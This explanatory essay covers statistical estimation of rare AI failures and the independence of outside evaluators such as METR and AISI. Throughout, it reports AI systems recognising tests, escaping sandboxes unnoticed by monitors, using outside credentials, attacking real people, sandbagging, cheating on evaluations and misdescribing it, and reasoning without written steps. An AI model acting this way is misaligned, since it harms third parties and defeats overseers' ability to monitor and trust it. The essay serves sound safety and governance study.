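Estimating the probability of a disaster from such results also requires estimates of the steps in between. Suppose people give an AI system a billion tasks a year and it attempts something dangerous in one in a million. Monitors stop 99% of those attempts, and one in 1,000 of the rest causes a disaster. That makes 1,000 attempts a year, ten of which get past the monitors, and an average of one disaster a century. If the monitors stop only half of the attempts, the average is one disaster every two years. Evaluators can help estimate the number of attempts and how many the monitors would stop, but they have almost no data on how often an attempt that gets past the monitors would cause a disaster.

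### Ten thousand clean trials

Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 trials that represent real use and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 under the 3/*n* rule, which gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of an event that has not occurred in *n* trials. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The evaluator would need about three billion trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a billion uses would produce fewer than one failure on average.

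How much this matters depends on the failure. A developer could tolerate 300,000 rude replies, but even one AI agent copying itself to an outside computer might be unacceptable.

Evaluators can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating on situations where a failure could be dangerous. Suppose one use in 10,000 puts the system in such a situation. If evaluators run all 10,000 trials in those situations and see no failures, the upper limit falls to about 30 dangerous failures in a billion uses. But they have to know how common those situations are and must not overlook any kind of dangerous situation, just as the vendor of a hurricane model must not leave a kind of storm out of its event set.

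Repeating the same prompts (the requests people type in) is less useful. If the 10,000 trials are 100 prompts run 100 times each, the evaluator has tested only 100 different prompts. If a few unusual prompts cause almost all failures, up to 3% of all prompts could still be dangerous.

### Extrapolating from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimated the chance *p* that a prompt would produce a harmful response. This was meant to give more information about each prompt than recording only whether it did. An AI system gives each possible next word a probability, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence even if the system never produces it in the test.

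The method converts each chance into a score, *s* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. It then looks only at the prompts with the highest scores. For many kinds of data, statistical theory predicts that the extreme values follow one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, called a Gumbel tail, in which the highest scores fall close to a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above *s*) = *as* + *b*

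They fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to rarer prompts. In a deployment with *n* prompts, the worst one should be at about the point where the share is 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

The slope *a* is negative, so the score rises with *n*. Converting the score back gives the chance that the worst prompt gets a harmful response. The method assumes that −ln *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same percentage each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

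Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that the top 1% of prompts have at least a 0.01% chance of a harmful response and the top 0.1% have at least a 0.1% chance. Between those two points, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in rarity, the forecasts are as follows.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt gets a harmful response |
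|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts at the top. If the second measurement had been 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been about 0.56% instead of 2.1%. The actual method reduces this sensitivity by using ten points instead of two, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast still depends on which prompts happen to be in the test.

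Researchers tested the forecasting method by generating 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from as few as 100 prompts and compared them with the actual figure for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they covered 100 times as many prompts as they were based on.

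The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts must have been wrong by factors of thousands. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method also tended to err on the side of caution, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

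In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues collected actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 prompts and searched them for useful instructions. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also forecast how often a system would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average, but a system may act differently with real tools than it does when answering such questions.

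This is much better evidence than a hurricane vendor can offer for its tail estimates, because Jones and colleagues could generate the larger sample and check. But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones, and criminals change their prompts when the first ones fail. The checks also covered deployments at most about 1,000 times as large as the test, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating a million-fold. Jones and colleagues describe this as only slightly more extrapolation on their graph. That seems too relaxed, because the ten highest scores don't show that the line stays straight that far out.

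The worst prompt also accounts for only part of the risk. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous. The method can estimate this combined risk too, but estimates based on tests of 1,000 prompts are off by a factor of about 20 on average.

### When a system suspects a test

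Even a huge test can mislead if the system behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a technical report from AISI, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

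The 3/*n* rule illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a system always behaves well when it considers that it may be in a test, and never considers this in real use. Only the 400 of 10,000 clean trials in which it didn't consider a test would then be informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%. This is an extreme case. A system that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. It may also suspect a test during much of its real work, which would make the trials more representative than they seem.

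Anthropic's own November 2026 results for Mythos 5.2 have the same weakness. Anthropic tested the system in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what it can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude systems to say it suspected a test. Anthropic said this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

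The drop from 39% to 3.1% could therefore come partly from better behaviour and partly from better recognition of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% while voicing less suspicion of being tested, which is mild evidence that suspicion doesn't explain the whole drop.

AISI's sandbox test produced a much higher figure than Anthropic's 3.1% because it measured how often the system escapes unnoticed once it tries, while Anthropic measured how often it oversteps. AISI told Mythos 5.2 to try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked its actions but not its written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier systems. Although AISI had switched off the safeguards on this pre-release version, the system refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor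 caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Evaluators detect whether a system suspects it is being tested mainly by reading the reasoning it writes down, and this method is becoming less dependable. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any steps. The previous best was about six minutes. A system that can do that much unwritten reasoning could also suspect a test without showing it in its written reasoning. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

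Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

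Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the system says it believes the situation is fake. This is sensible because a system that mistakes real people for simulated ones can do real harm. A bad result is therefore usually more informative than a clean one.

A bad test result still doesn't show how often the failure happens in real use. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software much less often when AISI told it that anything not specifically listed was out of bounds. The 29.2% figure therefore applies to one set of instructions with Astra's safeguards off, and nobody knows how many real users write similar instructions.

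### Missed abilities and later versions

Evaluators can underestimate a system's abilities if they don't give it enough time, tools or help. AISI limited some of its hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that AI systems read and write. The limit makes systems easier to compare but understates what they can do (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments, and an attacker with enough money could do the same.

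A system may also deliberately do worse in an evaluation than it could, which is called "sandbagging". OpenAI found examples of this when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

Cheating has the opposite effect, since a system that finds the answer online looks more capable than it is. AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these figures as lower limits because its monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the systems about their cheating didn't help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

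Developers also keep changing their systems. One version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's network attack in three of ten attempts, and its replacement completed it in six of ten. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would do at least that much better by chance about 13% of the time. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and no earlier system had completed that attack. Even an accurate report on the older version would have been out of date within about a month.

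### Who selects, pays and publishes

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is creating for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. At the highest level, six METR employees have had desks, company laptops and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors since October 2026. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's AI systems.

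AISI, by contrast, belongs to a government department and tests systems before release, but Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that the institute cannot approve or ban them.

| Evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | The UK government created it, and developers cooperate with it | The UK government | AISI publishes reports and shares its findings with developers |
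| METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, while AI companies supply access and tokens | METR, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not given in NDTV's report | SecureBio, if Anthropic approves |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not given in NDTV's report | Faculty, with narrower rights than METR |
| METR, at OpenAI after the July 2026 hacking incident | OpenAI | Donors, while AI companies supply access and tokens | METR published its findings in August 2026 |

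METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This avoids the most obvious fault of the mortgage ratings before 2008, which the banks paid for. But METR still depends on the companies for tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back.

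Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR seems to meet the financial requirement. Operational independence is harder to claim when an evaluator can't do its work without the company's laptops. Bank examiners also use the bank's records, but the bank can't refuse to be examined.

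The right to publish was the hardest point to settle. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared publication would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic then gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can also publicly object to a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

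In its December report, the government evaluator AISI gives results for a system code-named DERWENT, which escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 32% of attempts, but does not disclose which company developed it. That company's customers therefore can't use the result to decide whether to trust its products.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research matters for rare failures because test results go out of date sooner and dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has tested for them. Anthropic showed METR data on each stage of training, the computing power it used, test scores for unreleased systems, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for future systems, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost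 of METR's report. METR also interviewed staff.

METR estimated that Anthropic's systems were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of this figure and thought the true one could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff claimed to work about 12 times as fast with AI.

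METR pointed out that the estimate could be too high. Anthropic's index of test scores covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Inside access changed the result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, and data on newer unreleased systems raised it to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public systems could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

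But readers can't check most of this. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, while Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

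Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a better reason for secrecy than a vendor of hurricane models has, because a rival copying a wind formula puts nobody in danger. But it doesn't explain why only one outside group should see the evidence, since a second group with the same access could have interpreted it independently without any of it becoming public.

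METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

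Secrecy was less of a problem in an earlier exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal systems and the reasoning those systems wrote. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A standard statement like this shows readers how far to rely on the evaluator's word.

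### The dispute at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees will tell them, which was at issue in a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

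Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. The three researchers wrote in a letter that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

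OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In the same statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and still planned to place them inside the company.

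Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the breach and the researchers say they don't know what it was. The dismissals could make evaluations worse even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal will probably say less to the next evaluator, and an evaluator who hears less may report less risk. A written list of what staff may share would reduce this problem, as would private interviews, which METR proposed a few days later.

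### Audit duties and proposals

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems to assess and reduce serious risks from them. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. In addition to running their own tests, developers that sign its safety chapter must normally choose qualified, independent evaluators to test their systems. They can skip the outside tests if the system is similar to one already known to be at least as safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. They must also keep monitoring their systems after release and report serious incidents to the authorities.

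In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House agreement that provides for independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore have to choose auditors before they know the standards, which makes it hard to judge whether an auditor has the right skills.

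In October 2026, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish their assessments promptly, and disclose limits on access and redactions. In July it had outlined how outside researchers could investigate an AI system's behaviour after an incident, including what access they would need. These proposals would make an assessment easier to interpret, but they don't specify how safe a system has to be before a company may release it.

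### Compared with checks on vendor models

| Check | Catastrophe models | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Florida publishes vendors' average losses by ZIP code and many of their tail estimates | Evaluators publish test results, but developers can redact evidence |
| Challenge | Specialists inspect the code, and insurers can't base rates on a model that fails | METR and AISI can criticise, but can't stop a release |
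| Monitoring | Reviewers ask vendors to explain changes since submission | Developers monitor their own systems, and METR now has staff inside Anthropic |
| Comparison with outcomes | Vendors compare their estimates with claims after each hurricane | Evaluators investigate some incidents, but seldom have a forecast to compare them with |

AI evaluation is weakest in the power it gives critics. American bank regulators want a model's critics to have enough standing to get it changed, and Florida's commission can refuse a model, but METR can only hope that a critical report embarrasses a company into acting. METR's advantage is that its six employees can see problems as they arise, whereas Florida's reviewers visit a vendor for a few days every couple of years.

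Evaluators could compare forecasts with outcomes much better than catastrophe modellers can, because a hurricane vendor gets only one new season a year, while popular AI systems handle billions of requests. Before a release, a developer could use a method like that of Jones and colleagues to forecast how often a particular behaviour will appear in every million uses, and publish the forecast. It could then count the cases and publish the result a month later. This would soon show if the method was overconfident, at least for behaviours common enough to appear.

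METR couldn't do that count itself under its present terms, because it can't access Anthropic's customer data. Anthropic could count the cases and let METR inspect how it classified them, much as Florida's reviewers watch a vendor run its model. This would test forecasts of dangerous responses and attempted escapes. It would be much less useful for testing forecasts of how often these lead to a catastrophe, because there would still be no catastrophes to count.
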